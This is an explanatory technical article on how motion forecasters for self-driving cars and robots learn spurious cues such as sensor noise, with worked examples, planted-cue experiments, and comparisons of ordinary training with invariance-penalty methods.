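# Spurious cues in motion forecasting for robots and autonomous vehicles

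## What a motion forecaster does and what counts as a spurious cue

A motion forecaster is a model that predicts where people and vehicles will move over the next few seconds, based on where they have just been. Self-driving cars and mobile robots need these predictions because they share space with others. A pedestrian's current position, for example, is not enough to determine whether an approaching car will have to stop. The forecaster is usually a neural network trained on many hours of recorded movement.

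Spurious cues are inputs that correlate with the future path in a set of recordings without causing it, such as a sensor's noise level or a parked car far down the street. A forecasting model can learn to rely on these cues, which helps it as long as the correlation holds. When a new sensor or a new city breaks the correlation, the predicted path can shrink, bend or miss the right manoeuvre, even though the person whose path is being predicted is moving just as before.

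### What goes in and what comes out

The target agent is the person or vehicle whose path the model predicts, and the ego vehicle is the robot or car that carries the sensors. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the usual inputs into four kinds: the target agent's recent states, the recent states of the road users around it, a detailed map with lanes and traffic lights, and other inputs, which can include the ego vehicle's planned path. Some models also receive ego status, which is the ego vehicle's measured speed, acceleration, turning rate and recent path. A diagram by Vanhoucke in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* lists "historical ego status" among the inputs of EMMA, a Waymo research model that outputs the car's own future waypoints.

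For training and testing, researchers cut each recording at a chosen moment. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) defines everything before the cut as history and everything after it as future, and the model must estimate the target agents' future from the map and the histories of all agents. The recording shows what the agents did next, so nobody has to label the right answer by hand.

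The forecaster outputs one or more possible paths, often with a likelihood for each. It may output several because the same history can lead to different futures. For example, a car approaching a junction may turn or go straight. A planner then uses these predictions to choose the ego vehicle's own path and speed. Forecasting and planning are not always separate. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a single decoder that both predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories for the car.

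Researchers commonly use two test settings. The older one uses ETH-UCY, a collection of pedestrian tracks from five scenes, including campuses and shopping streets. The model observes 8 positions over 3.2 seconds and predicts the next 12 over 4.8 seconds, so one step lasts 0.4 seconds. Researchers normally train on four of the scenes and test on the fifth.

The other setting is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) built it from more than 100,000 street scenes in six US cities and described it in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. It includes positions sampled ten times a second, maps and traffic signals. According to *MotionLM* (2023), the model receives the first second of each example and must predict the next eight seconds by proposing six paths, with likelihoods, for each target agent.

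### Scoring a predicted path

The standard scores measure the distance in metres between predicted and true positions. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of that distance over all predicted steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. When a model predicts several paths, minADE is the ADE of the path closest to the true one.

Suppose a pedestrian walks straight ahead at one metre per step, and a model proposes two paths for the next three steps. Each pair in the table lists metres forward, then metres to the side.

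| Step | True position | Path A | Error of A | Path B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 m | (1, 0.1) | 0.1 m |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (1.0, 0) | 1.0 m | (2, 0.2) | 0.2 m |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 m | (3, 0.3) | 0.3 m |

Path A has an ADE of 1.0 m and an FDE of 1.5 m. It shows path shrinkage because its direction is right but its length is half of what it should be. Path B has an ADE of 0.2 m and an FDE of 0.3 m. The minADE of the pair is therefore 0.2 m, even if the model gave path A a likelihood of 90 per cent.

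This matters because a planner does not know the true future and so cannot pick the predicted path closest to it. Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023) note in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* that practical systems usually plan with only one prediction per agent. Ettinger and colleagues also found that letting a model propose more paths is enough to lower minADE, and they added a second score that penalises confident wrong paths. A model can therefore have a good minADE even when the path the planner uses is badly shortened.

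### Ordinary training and the constant-velocity yardstick

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the model to minimise its average error over all training examples pooled together. The error is often the squared distance between predicted and true positions. The model can learn to rely on any input that lowers this error, whatever the reason.

The simplest baseline for judging a trained network is the constant-velocity forecast, which repeats the target agent's last observed step. If a pedestrian moved 0.5 m north between the last two observations, the forecast is another 0.5 m north at every future step. The method has no parameters to train and ignores neighbours, maps and ego status, so it cannot pick up a spurious cue from any of them. However, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) note in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian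 Motion Prediction* that the forecast is sensitive to noise, since it uses two raw positions without smoothing.

On ETH-UCY, constant acceleration did far worse than constant velocity, with an ADE of 0.84 m against 0.39 m, even though people do speed up and slow down. This is because a wrong speed estimate causes a position error that grows in proportion to time, while a wrong acceleration estimate causes one that grows with the square of time, as *SANDO* (2026) explains. After 4.8 seconds, a speed estimate that is off by 0.5 m/s puts the forecast 2.4 m off, and an acceleration estimate that is off by 0.5 m/s² puts it about 5.8 m off. The trajectory planner in *SANDO*, which is for robots among moving obstacles, therefore still forecasts their motion with constant velocity.

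Learned models have a mixed record against this baseline. Schöller and colleagues found that it beat the neural networks of the time when each method predicted one path. Uhlemann and colleagues repeated the comparison with five networks, four of them newer, and none beat the baseline. Networks do beat it when they can predict twenty paths and only the best one is scored, as in the newer results in *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025).

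| Data | Constant velocity, one path | Best learned model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY pedestrians | 0.39 m | 0.44 m, one path | Schöller and colleagues |
| ETH-UCY pedestrians | 0.52 m | 0.555 m, one path | Uhlemann and colleagues |
| ETH-UCY pedestrians | 0.52 m | 0.20 m, best of 20 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Waymo pedestrians | 1.55 m | 0.63 m, best of 6 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Waymo vehicles | 11.0 m | 1.34 m, best of 6 | Ettinger and colleagues |

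The first two rows give different errors for the same method on the same dataset. Part of the difference may be because Schöller and colleagues kept tracks with as few as two future steps, and shorter futures are easier to predict.

The Waymo rows overstate the networks' advantage for two reasons. The constant-velocity model had one predicted path per agent while the networks had six, and the dataset's makers deliberately favoured target agents that do not move at constant velocity. Even so, a gap of almost ten metres for vehicles is too large for scoring alone to explain. Vehicles follow bends and stop at lights, and a constant-velocity forecast cannot represent either. Among the learned models, adding the map, traffic signals and interactions between road users cut the vehicle error from 2.63 m to 1.34 m, with six paths in both cases. Context helps predict where a car will go, so removing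 all of it to avoid spurious cues would make forecasts considerably less accurate.

### Environments and distribution shift

Ordinary training minimises an average error that depends on where the examples come from. An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one place or one type of sensor. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) attributes frequent failures of forecasters in real driving to shifts in how people behave and in their surroundings.

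Most people in the ETH-UCY scene called Hotel walk along the vertical axis of the coordinate system, while in the other four scenes most walk along the horizontal one. Schöller and colleagues trained a simple network on absolute positions from the other four scenes and got an ADE of 1.59 m at Hotel. When they gave it relative movements instead, so that it could no longer associate a coordinate with a direction of travel, the error dropped to 0.45 m. Randomly rotating the training tracks reduced it to 0.30 m, close to the 0.27 m of a constant-velocity model. The network trained on absolute positions had learned, without a map, which way people usually walk in the training scenes.

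A change of place can do less damage than this, depending on what the model relied on as well as the size of the shift. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on ETH-UCY and tested them on pedestrian tracks from a dataset not used in training. One version of a network called Trajectron++ had an error of 46.8 pixels, compared with 18.8 for constant velocity and about 14.5 for another network, EigenTrajectory. The networks had twenty attempts, while constant velocity had one.

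### Predicting is different from causing

A spurious cue is an input that helps predict the target agent's future path but does not cause it. Knowing the cue makes a guess about the path more accurate, but changing the cue alone would not change where the agent goes. In the notation of causal inference, P(path | cue) differs from P(path), but P(path | do(cue)) equals P(path), where "do" means that someone sets the cue instead of only observing it.

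*CausalVAD* (2026), a paper on self-driving models that combine perception, prediction and planning, gives the example of training data in which vehicles brake mostly at intersections. A model trained on this data may learn to predict deceleration from the intersection alone. Drivers usually brake there because of a red light, a stop sign or crossing traffic, so a model that relies on this shortcut will wrongly predict a slowdown at a green light on an empty road.

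Causes themselves are not all equally stable from place to place. Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, separate three groups of variables behind human motion:

- **Stable causes**, which hold for everyone everywhere. Inertia is the plainest case: a cyclist at full speed cannot stop within half a metre in any country.
- **Local habits**, which do shape the path but differ between sites, such as driving on the left or right, or the distance people keep from one another.
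- **Spurious features**, which have no direct influence on the path, such as the level of measurement noise. Their statistical link with the path can change drastically with the conditions.

Simpler schemes misclassify the middle group. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) describes an earlier method that treats invariant features as causal and variant ones as spurious. Left-hand traffic varies between countries but plainly affects where cars go, so a strict two-way division would wrongly count it as spurious. A model that ignored it would forecast poorly in Tokyo. Waymo's *Partnering with Nihon Kotsu and GO on our first international road trip* (2024) announced that the company's driving system would "learn and adapt to left-hand traffic" there, and Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* credits professional drivers with a year of work on that adaptation. A forecaster should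 learn the driving habits of each new place and stop using only the cues that are spurious.

According to Liu and colleagues, the two also tend to cause different kinds of error. A model with the wrong habit makes inaccurate predictions that should still be physically plausible, whereas a model that relies on a spurious link can make catastrophic errors when that link no longer holds.

### Three cues in everyday situations

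Measurement noise can be a spurious cue. In a crowd, people hide one another from the sensors, which makes their measured positions jitter, and they also swerve to avoid each other. Liu and colleagues point out that crowding therefore makes noisy measurements and curved paths occur together. A model can then learn to predict a swerve from noise. After a change of sensor or tracking software, the measurements of someone walking straight across an empty square may be just as noisy, and the model may wrongly predict a swerve. Liu and colleagues reproduced the problem with a planted noise cue.

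*Irrelevant road users.* A long row of parked cars often marks a residential street, where traffic is slow. If someone towed away the parked car at the far end, a van passing the near end would carry on as before. A forecaster that has learned to associate many parked cars with low speed may nevertheless predict a shorter path for the van when that car is present. Researchers can look for this dependence using scenes in which people have labelled the irrelevant road users.

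*The vehicle's own past motion.* In recordings of human driving, a car that has slowed for the past second usually keeps slowing, because its driver has seen a red light. A model that receives ego status can copy the slowing and make little use of the light. If the light then turns green, continuing the pattern would still lead to a stop. This cue is less clearly spurious than the other two, because a moving car has inertia and its present speed does affect its next position. The spurious part is inferring from past slowing that there is a reason to stop.

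The same input channel can carry both a cause and a spurious cue. For example, data on neighbouring vehicles can include one about to cut in, which affects the motion being forecast, and one parked two streets away, whose correlation with that motion would be spurious.

### Why the length of a path matters

Suppose a pedestrian walks towards a traffic lane at 1.25 m/s while a car approaches at 50 km/h. An accurate 4.8-second forecast is 6 m long, so it reaches the lane when the pedestrian is 6 m away. This gives the planner 4.8 seconds of warning before the pedestrian steps into the lane, and the car travels about 67 m in that time. If the forecast is half as long as it should be, it does not reach the lane until the pedestrian is 3 m away. Until then, the planner treats the crossing as clear and the car keeps its speed. The warning comes only 2.4 seconds ahead, in which time the car travels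 about 33 m. Braking from 50 km/h at a firm 3 m/s² takes about 32 m, which leaves almost no room for system delays.

A forecast path that is too long causes the opposite mistake. The pedestrian slows and stops at the kerb, but the forecast path continues into the lane, so the car brakes for a crossing that does not happen. The braking jolts passengers, and a driver following closely may hit the car from behind. These harms are usually less serious than hitting a pedestrian.

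The danger of a prediction error depends on the geometry. When the vehicle ahead in the same lane is braking, the dangerous error is predicting too long a path for it, because the planner then leaves too small a gap. ADE and FDE do not measure this danger. A path that ends 3 m short of the true position has the same FDE as one that ends 3 m beyond it.

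## Why training rewards such cues and why predicted paths shrink

Ordinary training rewards the use of any input that lowers the average error, so a forecaster can come to depend on a cue that accompanies the motion without causing it. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under different conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use location, where a person would have used shape, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the objects' positions no longer matched their type.

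Three rules could distinguish the stars from the moons in the training pictures: shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on similar pictures can show which rule a network learned. Geirhos and colleagues add that much larger datasets still contain such coincidences. So a good score on held-out recordings from the same streets and sensors does not show which inputs a forecaster relies on.

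### An illustration with a noise reading

In an invented example, half the pedestrians in a recording walk straight and cover 6 m during the forecast period, while the other half turn and cover 3 m. The only input is a noise reading σ, which equals α for straight walkers and 2α for turning ones, where α depends on the sensor. These values follow the rule Liu and colleagues used for their planted cue, σ = α(γ + 1), where γ measures how sharply the velocity changes. Here γ is 0 for a straight walk and 1 for a turn.

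With α = 1, straight walkers have σ = 1 and turning walkers have σ = 2. The best line through these points is

distance = 9 − 3σ,

and it predicts every training example perfectly. Now someone installs a noisier sensor. A straight walker moves exactly as before, but the reading is higher and the forecast is shorter.

| α | σ of a straight walker | Forecast from 9 − 3σ | Forecast without σ | True distance |
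|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 m | 4.5 m | 6 m |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 6 m | 4.5 m | 6 m |
| 2 | 2 | 3 m | 4.5 m | 6 m |
| 3 | 3 | 0 m | 4.5 m | 6 m |

More noise shortens the predicted path because noise was correlated with shorter paths in the training data. For the same reason, a less noisy sensor makes the predicted path too long.

If the training data had come from the α = 2 sensor instead, the best line would have been 9 − 1.5σ. The fitted slope differs between the two environments, which is a sign that σ has no fixed relation to distance. Some training methods penalise such differences.

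Ordinary training pools the two environments and loses this information. With equal numbers of examples from each sensor, the best single line is roughly 6.6 − 0.95σ. This line fits neither sensor exactly, but its mean squared error is 1.2 m², compared with 2.25 m² for a model that ignores σ, so training still keeps the cue. With the more varied data, the slope is gentler than before, but the forecast for a straight walker still reaches zero, now at α = 7 instead of α = 3.

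Ignoring σ gives a forecast of 4.5 m for everyone. This is wrong by 1.5 m for each pedestrian under every sensor, a mean squared error of 2.25 m², whereas the line fitted at α = 1 has no error in the training conditions. When the sensor changes, the line's mean squared error over both groups is 22.5(α − 1)² m², so using the cue is better than ignoring it only while α is within about 32 per cent of its training value.

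### An illustration with two matching cues

A real forecaster also receives past positions, which already show how fast someone is walking and in which direction, so it could in principle ignore the noise reading. It may still depend on that reading because of how training divides the model's reliance between two inputs that carry the same information.

Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SCAP*, analyse this case for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. In demonstrations, the scene often gives away what the instruction asks for, so a robot can learn to ignore the instruction. Their model reduces the problem to an instruction cue D, which determines the correct action, and a visual cue Z, which always equals D in the training data. The visual cue enters at a larger scale κ, which makes it the "louder" of the two. The prediction is

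κ·w·Z + v·D,

where w and v are weights that start at zero. Writing a for κ·w and d for v, the prediction becomes aZ + dD. Since Z and D agree and the target is D, the remaining error is proportional to 1 − a − d.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the scale of its input. The weight v therefore grows at the rate 1 − a − d, and w grows κ times as fast. Because a is κ times w, the scale counts twice:

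- a grows at the rate g(1 − a − d), where g = κ²
- d grows at the rate 1 − a − d

Both start at zero, so a is always g times d. Growth stops when a + d = 1 and the training error is zero. At that point

a = g/(g + 1) and d = 1/(g + 1).

If the visual cue is three times as large as the instruction cue, then g = 9, so the visual cue supplies nine tenths of the prediction and the instruction cue supplies one tenth. Once the error reaches zero, so does the gradient, and the instruction's weight stops growing.

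Suppose everyone on a wide footpath keeps to the right. People walk north or south at 0.5 m per time step and cover 6 m in twelve steps. The forecaster receives a person's displacement over the last time step (0.5 m north or south) and their distance from the centre line (1.5 m east or west). Northbound people are always on the east side, so either input is enough to predict the path. The position input is three times as large, and after training it contributes 5.4 m of the 6 m forecast, while the last displacement contributes 0.6 m.

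This forecaster makes no errors on the training data. But when someone walks north along the centre line, the position input is zero and the forecast is 0.6 m, a tenth of the true distance. For someone walking north on the left-hand side, the position input has the opposite sign and the forecast is 4.8 m *south*. Rescaling both inputs to the same size before training (g = 1) would only partly help. Each input would then contribute half, and the forecast for the person on the centre line would be 3 m.

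Lin and colleagues' formula for reversed cues gives a loss of 2a² when Z points the wrong way. For g = 9, that loss is 1.62, higher than the 0.5 that a model would have if it always predicted zero.

### How far this carries over to neural networks

When the two cues agree exactly, many pairs of weights fit the data equally well, so the starting point and the input scales determine which pair training reaches. If each cue instead had some independent noise, a linear model would have a single best pair of weights, and enough training would reach it regardless of the input scales.

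Nonlinear networks can rely too heavily on a feature because it is easy to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this ease of extraction from how reliably a feature indicates the answer. In one experiment on generated data, one of two features was 64 times as large as the other but pointed to the correct label in only 85 per cent of cases, against 90 per cent for the other. Nonlinear networks relied on the larger feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks had a stronger bias. The paper also proves, for simplified two-layer networks, that the bias from scale is absent in linear networks and present in those with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type. Motion forecasters are nonlinear, so they could favour an easily extracted cue even if it is slightly less reliable than the true cause. However,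 the experiments were on classification and did not measure how strong the effect is in a forecaster.

A cue can also gain an advantage by being common. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study linear networks trained on groups of unequal size, such as photographs in which most waterbirds appear in front of water. The features of the larger group are learned faster and keep more influence after training has finished. In a simple case, where the groups' centres lie at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, the output at the centre of a group is

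π/(V + π),

where π is the group's share of the data and V is the average variance within groups. The correct output has size 1. With V = 0.1, a group with 90 per cent of the data gets 0.9, and a group with 10 per cent gets only 0.5. The rare group's output has shrunk by half. With V = 0.001 both are at least 0.99, so the imbalance matters only when examples within a group vary.

This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are unbiased, because they varied the size of a feature, while Lim and colleagues varied the number of examples that have it. The proof by Hermann and colleagues also assumes a small variance, and the effect of group size disappears when the variance is small.

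The training procedure may matter too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that features explaining more of the variance are learned first, and that computing each update from the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while the random variation from small batches favours the correct features. Small batches would not help in the footpath example, because the two inputs agree in every case, so every batch increases their contributions to the forecast in the same nine-to-one ratio.

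### Which failures this explains

The illustrations show that a cue can shorten the predicted path either because its value has moved in the direction associated with shorter paths in training, or because it contributed most of the predicted distance and is now missing. They also explain why failures can seem sudden. Tests within the training range show little or no error, but beyond that range the error grows with the square of the change in the cue. Liu and colleagues measured this kind of shrinkage in a neural network.

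A competing explanation for shrinking paths does not need a spurious cue. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards a constant, which is roughly the best prediction a model could make without using the input. Unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms dominate the output. The pattern held across eight datasets of images and text, with exceptions such as inputs designed to fool the network.

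For a forecaster trained on squared error, that constant would be the average future movement. If people in the data walk in all directions, their movements cancel out and the average is close to zero, so any unfamiliar input could produce a path that barely leaves the starting point. If the software first rotates every track so that the person faces forward, the average is an ordinary walking distance. The noise example suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart: as α rises, a forecast that follows the cue falls to zero and then turns negative, whereas one that drifts to the average would settle near 4.5 m. Kang and colleagues did not test motion forecasters, and the shrinkage that Liu and colleagues measured is compatible with both explanations.

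Neither illustration explains how a forecaster comes to omit a possible turn. Suppose a model proposes two paths for a car at a junction, one straight on and one to the left. A spurious cue might make the left turn disappear while the straight path keeps its correct length. The models above cannot show this failure because they output only a single number. If half the cars turn and half go straight, a single forecast trained on squared error falls between the two, which is a different fault. The classification experiments are closer to the junction example, since choosing a manoeuvre resembles choosing a label, but they do not show how a network distributes a limited number of paths among possible manoeuvres.

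### The case for using non-causal cues

Results from other fields suggest that limiting a forecaster to causal inputs can make it less accurate. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In the diabetes task, the causal inputs included education and former smoking, while high blood pressure counted as an effect of the disease. In all 16 tasks, models with every available input were more accurate than models with only causal inputs, both in the original domain and in a new one.

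Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, explain that some of the causes are often missing from the data and that a non-causal input can stand in for them. For example, when a lorry hides a traffic light, stationary cars in the next lane suggest that the light is red, even though they do not make the target agent stop. A forecaster that ignored those cars would lose useful information.

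In their main example, the outcome is C₁ + C₂ plus noise. C₁ is hidden from the model, whose inputs are C₂ and a proxy X, which equals C₁ − C₂ plus separate noise. All the causes and noise terms are independent with variance 1. If training contains no shifts, the best forecast from C₂ alone has a mean squared error of 2, and adding X reduces it to 1.5. If X gains extra noise of variance v after training, the error of the forecast that uses X rises to 1.5 + 0.25v. Using X therefore still helps until v reaches 2, when the variance of its noise has tripled. X helps even more if the average of C₁ changes, as when a new city has more red lights.

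Reversing the link between a non-causal input and the outcome does more damage than adding noise. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, simulated an outcome linked to one causal input and several non-causal ones, with s as the strength of the non-causal links. They trained models at s = 1. The model with all inputs predicted better when s stayed at 1, but the model with only the causal input predicted better when s changed to −1. If the inputs are independent, the non-causal ones improve predictions when s is above ½ and worsen them when it is below.

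Machlanski and colleagues also reexamined three of the datasets with the largest gaps in Nastl and Hardt's study. Many non-causal inputs had nearly the same relation to the outcome across domains, while for several supposedly causal inputs that relation changed a lot. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a spurious link breaks. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes the same criticism of many popular benchmarks, where ordinary training often scores best. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that pooling varied test examples can make spurious correlations look rarer than they are.

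Using the cue is better when it stands in for an important unobserved cause and the link between them keeps most of its strength wherever the model will operate. Dropping it is better when the other inputs already contain the causes, or when the link may weaken badly or reverse. The choice also depends on how large a shift the model must handle. If all the causes are observed and the way they produce the outcome stays the same, a causal model has the lowest worst-case error under arbitrarily large shifts, but it can have a higher error under mild ones. By these criteria, the stationary cars are worth using. The noise reading is not, because past positions show directly whether someone is turning and a software update can suddenly change the noise.

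Zuo and Wang's method selects which inputs to use in each new environment from the inputs observed there, without knowing the outcomes. They tested it on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with weather data as inputs and each day as an environment. Its mean squared error was 33.8, against 35.1 for a model that always used all four weather inputs. A method that used only inputs with a stable link to rentals identified none, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.4. A more flexible model, which adjusted the weight of every input each day, had the lowest error, 30.4. On census data about income, the gain from selecting inputs was very small.

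This approach has two practical drawbacks for a forecaster. It needs a batch of observations from the new conditions before it can choose, so it offers no protection in the first moments after a sensor changes. It also cannot always distinguish a harmless shift from a harmful one. In Zuo and Wang's example, greater variation in the hidden cause and greater noise in the proxy can produce exactly the same distribution of inputs. The proxy becomes more informative in the first case and less informative in the second, so no method that uses only the inputs can choose correctly in both.

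## Experiments that plant a known cue

Researchers can rarely tell from recorded traffic which inputs a forecasting model relies on, because many inputs change together from one scene to the next. To isolate the effect of one input, they can add an artificial one to the recordings. They choose a formula that links this input to the path the model must predict, train the model on the modified recordings, and then test it with a different formula while keeping the recorded movements the same. Any change in the predicted path must come from the added input.

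Liu and colleagues ran such an experiment on pedestrian forecasting, using a simulated noise reading as the cue, and a second group later repeated it with the same code. Both times, ordinary training produced a forecaster that failed badly when the reading rose above the range used in training. However, the printed formula for the reading has an odd feature that affects how far this result applies to real sensors.

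### The setup

The pedestrian tracks come from ETH-UCY, and the forecaster is STGAT, a network from 2019. STGAT processes each track one time step at a time with a recurrent network (an LSTM). A graph attention network then weighs the influence of neighbours, a second LSTM models how that influence changes over time, and a third predicts the future path. The first LSTM normally receives the x and y coordinates at each step. Liu and colleagues added a third input to it, the noise reading σ, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

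The reading at step t is

σ_t = α(γ_t + 1), with γ_t = |u_{t+8} − u_t|²,

where u_t is the person's movement in metres from position t to position t + 1. So γ measures how much the velocity changes over eight steps, or 3.2 seconds, and α sets the scale of the reading. A pedestrian walking at 1.25 m/s moves 0.5 m per step, which gives these values:

| Change over the eight steps | γ | σ at α = 1 | σ at α = 8 | σ at α = 64 |
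|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Stops | 0.25 | 1.25 | 10 | 80 |
| Turns through 90 degrees | 0.5 | 1.5 | 12 | 96 |
| Turns back | 1 | 2 | 16 | 128 |

No noise enters the coordinates themselves. Raising α changes only what the third input reports about them.

Liu and colleagues trained the forecaster on four places (Hotel, Univ, Zara1 and Zara2) with α set to 1, 2, 4 and 8. They tested it on a fifth, ETH, with α doubling from 1 to 64. It predicted one path per person, and they ran each experiment with five random seeds.

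### Errors triple and paths shrink

All the training methods did well within the training range. At α = 64, eight times the largest training value, the ordinarily trained forecaster's ADE reached about 3.0 m, roughly three times its level in the training range. A counterfactual method that Chen and colleagues published in 2021 did slightly better, at about 2.5 m. Forecasters trained with an invariance penalty were much less sensitive to α.

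Liu and colleagues also plotted the forecasts for one test case at increasing values of α, keeping the observed track and the true future the same. With ordinary training and with the counterfactual method, the predicted path gets much shorter as α rises, as if the person had abruptly slowed down. With the invariance penalty, its length hardly changes.

The paper draws only one case and reports no average path length, so it does not establish that the other paths shrank too. A higher ADE could also come from paths that bend the wrong way or run too far. The size of the errors in the later rerun helps narrow down the cause.

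### The counterfactual method subtracts a bias

The method of Chen and colleagues aims to remove the part of a forecast that does not depend on what the person has done. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), it makes a second, counterfactual prediction, treats this as the bias and subtracts it from the original one. The same network makes the second prediction, with a fixed stand-in replacing the person's observed track. The network is trained so that the difference between the two predictions matches the true path.

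Suppose most people in the training scenes head for an exit on the right, and the network has learned to shift every forecast 1 m to the right. The forecast made with the stand-in track still contains that 1 m shift. Subtracting it leaves the part of the forecast that depends on the person's own movement.

This works less well for the noise reading, which is part of the track. Suppose the forecast is m + bσ, where m comes from the observed movement and b is the weight on the reading. If the stand-in has its own fixed reading σ₀ and contributes m₀ from its movement, the corrected forecast is

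(m + bσ) − (m₀ + bσ₀) = (m − m₀) + b(σ − σ₀).

The corrected forecast still changes with σ at the rate b, so the subtraction removed only a constant. The cue would cancel if the stand-in kept the person's actual reading. An error of 2.5 m at α = 64 suggests that little of the cue cancelled in practice, although a real network is not a simple sum like this one.

Liu and colleagues instead object that the counterfactual method pools and shuffles the data from all places before training, which throws away the information about which correlations are stable from place to place. Their own method keeps the data from each place separate.

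### The invariance penalty

Ordinary training needs only one average error. With the invariance penalty, training computes an average error R_e for each environment e and minimises the average over environments of

R_e + λ‖∇_g R_e‖².

The decoder, g, is the part of the network that turns extracted features into a path. The gradient ∇_g R_e shows how to change the decoder to lower the error in environment e alone. If the decoder is already optimal for that environment, given the features it receives, the gradient is zero and so is the penalty.

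Ordinary training can stop at a decoder that two environments would change by equal amounts in opposite directions. The penalty discourages this because it uses squared gradients, which do not cancel. In the earlier example with two sensors, the pooled line had a mean squared error of 1.2 m². At that line, one sensor's data would lower the slope and the other's would raise it, with gradients of +3.2 and −3.2. The intercept gradients are +1.4 and −1.4. Both pairs cancel in the pooled average, but the penalty is about 12 before multiplying by λ.

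If the encoder discards σ, the decoder can only predict a constant, 4.5 m. The mean squared error is higher, at 2.25 m², but both gradients are zero. The forecaster that uses the cue has the lower loss in ordinary training, but in penalised training the one that ignores it does once λ exceeds about 0.09.

The weight λ therefore sets how much accuracy in the training places the designer trades for agreement between them. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary training. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 100 and found that larger weights made the forecaster more robust to changes in α.

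The penalty cannot separate spurious cues from local habits, because both vary between environments. Liu and colleagues tested this with simulated pedestrians who stayed at least 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 m apart in training and 0.6 m apart in one of the tests. The penalty barely changed the ADE, which was 0.191 m with it and 0.192 m without it. Adding a second encoder for local habits lowered the ADE to 0.107 m, but this changes the network as well as the training objective.

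On the original ETH-UCY data, without the planted cue and with Hotel held out, the penalty lowered the ADE from 0.536 m to 0.457 m, with a standard deviation of 0.054 m between runs. This is some evidence that the penalty helps with natural differences between places. The error is still well above the 0.27 m that Schöller and colleagues reported for constant velocity at Hotel, though the tracks they selected may have been easier to predict.

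### The 2023 rerun

Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Schulte and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting*, repeated the experiment to compare their model, GCRL, with the earlier methods. They used the same formula, training values of α and test place, and ran the earlier methods with the code Liu and colleagues had released. The table lists the ADE at each tested α, then the FDE, in metres.

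| Method | ADE, α = 8 | ADE, α = 16 | ADE, α = 32 | ADE, α = 64 | FDE, α = 8 | FDE, α = 16 | FDE, α = 32 | FDE, α = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.80 | 2.15 | 2.64 | 2.68 | 1.37 | 3.80 | 4.44 | 4.48 |
| Counterfactual | 0.80 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 2.68 | 1.59 | 2.68 | 3.90 | 4.52 |
| Invariance penalty, λ = 1 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.52 | 1.96 | 1.65 | 1.76 | 2.55 | 3.35 |
| Invariance penalty, λ = 3 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.27 | 1.67 | 1.87 | 2.20 | 2.33 |
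| Invariance penalty, λ = 5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.56 | 1.79 | 1.83 | 1.90 | 2.58 |
| GCRL | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

With ordinary training, most of the increase in error comes at the first step outside the training range. Doubling α from 8 to 16 adds 1.35 m to the ADE, and the next two doublings together add only 0.53 m. The first doubling matters more in practice than the result at α = 64, because a new sensor or tracker is more likely to double a noise reading than to multiply it by eight.

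The rerun confirms the main result, but several details differ. At α = 64, ordinary training gives 2.68 m, compared with about 3.0 m in Liu and colleagues' results. The counterfactual method also gives 2.68 m, instead of 2.5 m, so it has no advantage at that setting, although it is clearly better at α = 16 and 32.

Liu and colleagues described the invariance penalty as on a par with the other methods inside the training range. In the rerun, however, the penalised forecasters' error at α = 8 is 0.11 to 0.18 m higher than with ordinary training, an increase of 14 to 23 per cent. They become more accurate than ordinary training somewhere between α = 8 and α = 16.

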